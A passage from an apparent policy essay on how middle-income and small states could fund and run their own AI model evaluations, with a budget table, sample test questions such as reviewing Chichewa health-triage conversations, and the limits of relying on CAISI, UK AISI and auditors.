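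| Joint work | A fifth of a $1.5m audit at AAL-2: $0.3m | Dues to a regional institute: $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$6.4m** | **$350,000** |

For $6.4 million a year, the middle-income state's institute could answer several questions without relying on anyone's word:

- Can a model that anyone can download break into a copy of a public hospital's network, and does a night shift of security staff stop it?
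- Do CAISI's or UK AISI's published scores for an open model hold up when local staff repeat the tests?
- Do the AI products that ministries buy mishandle patients' records or payments in Portuguese, and has a supplier changed the model since the last check?

The importer could act on the answers through purchasing rules and by strengthening its own networks. Its share of an audit would give it better evidence about one developer's internal testing, though it would still depend on the auditor's judgement. It couldn't measure the full ability of an unreleased closed model or establish that such a model is aligned. On both questions, it would have to weigh reports from CAISI, UK AISI and the auditors, but staff who had run similar tests would recognise a weak report.

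The small state should start with the services its people already use. Suppose a health ministry has an AI triage service in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language. Reviewers who spent three minutes on each conversation could read 3,000 randomly chosen ones in 150 hours. If they found no serious failures, the true rate of such failures would probably be below 0.1 per cent. The team could also write ten tasks based on local mobile-money fraud and run each ten times on five models. These 500 runs would show which models help with such crimes and how reliably. The eight rented processors could hold many open models, though not one as large as Kimi K3.

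These questions are modest, but the state would choose them, run the tests and own the results. Adan and colleagues call a position like this "constrained independence" because the evaluators control the work and lack only the resources to do more.

The small state could not test for itself whether a frontier model can attack a power station or help make a pathogen. It would have to rely on the regional institute or, if there were none, on published work from Britain and elsewhere. Its four staff could still read those reports critically, check whether the tests covered the systems their country uses, and compare the findings of institutes that answer to different governments. They could also advise the ministry to install security updates and keep backups offline, which would protect its hospitals whichever report was right.
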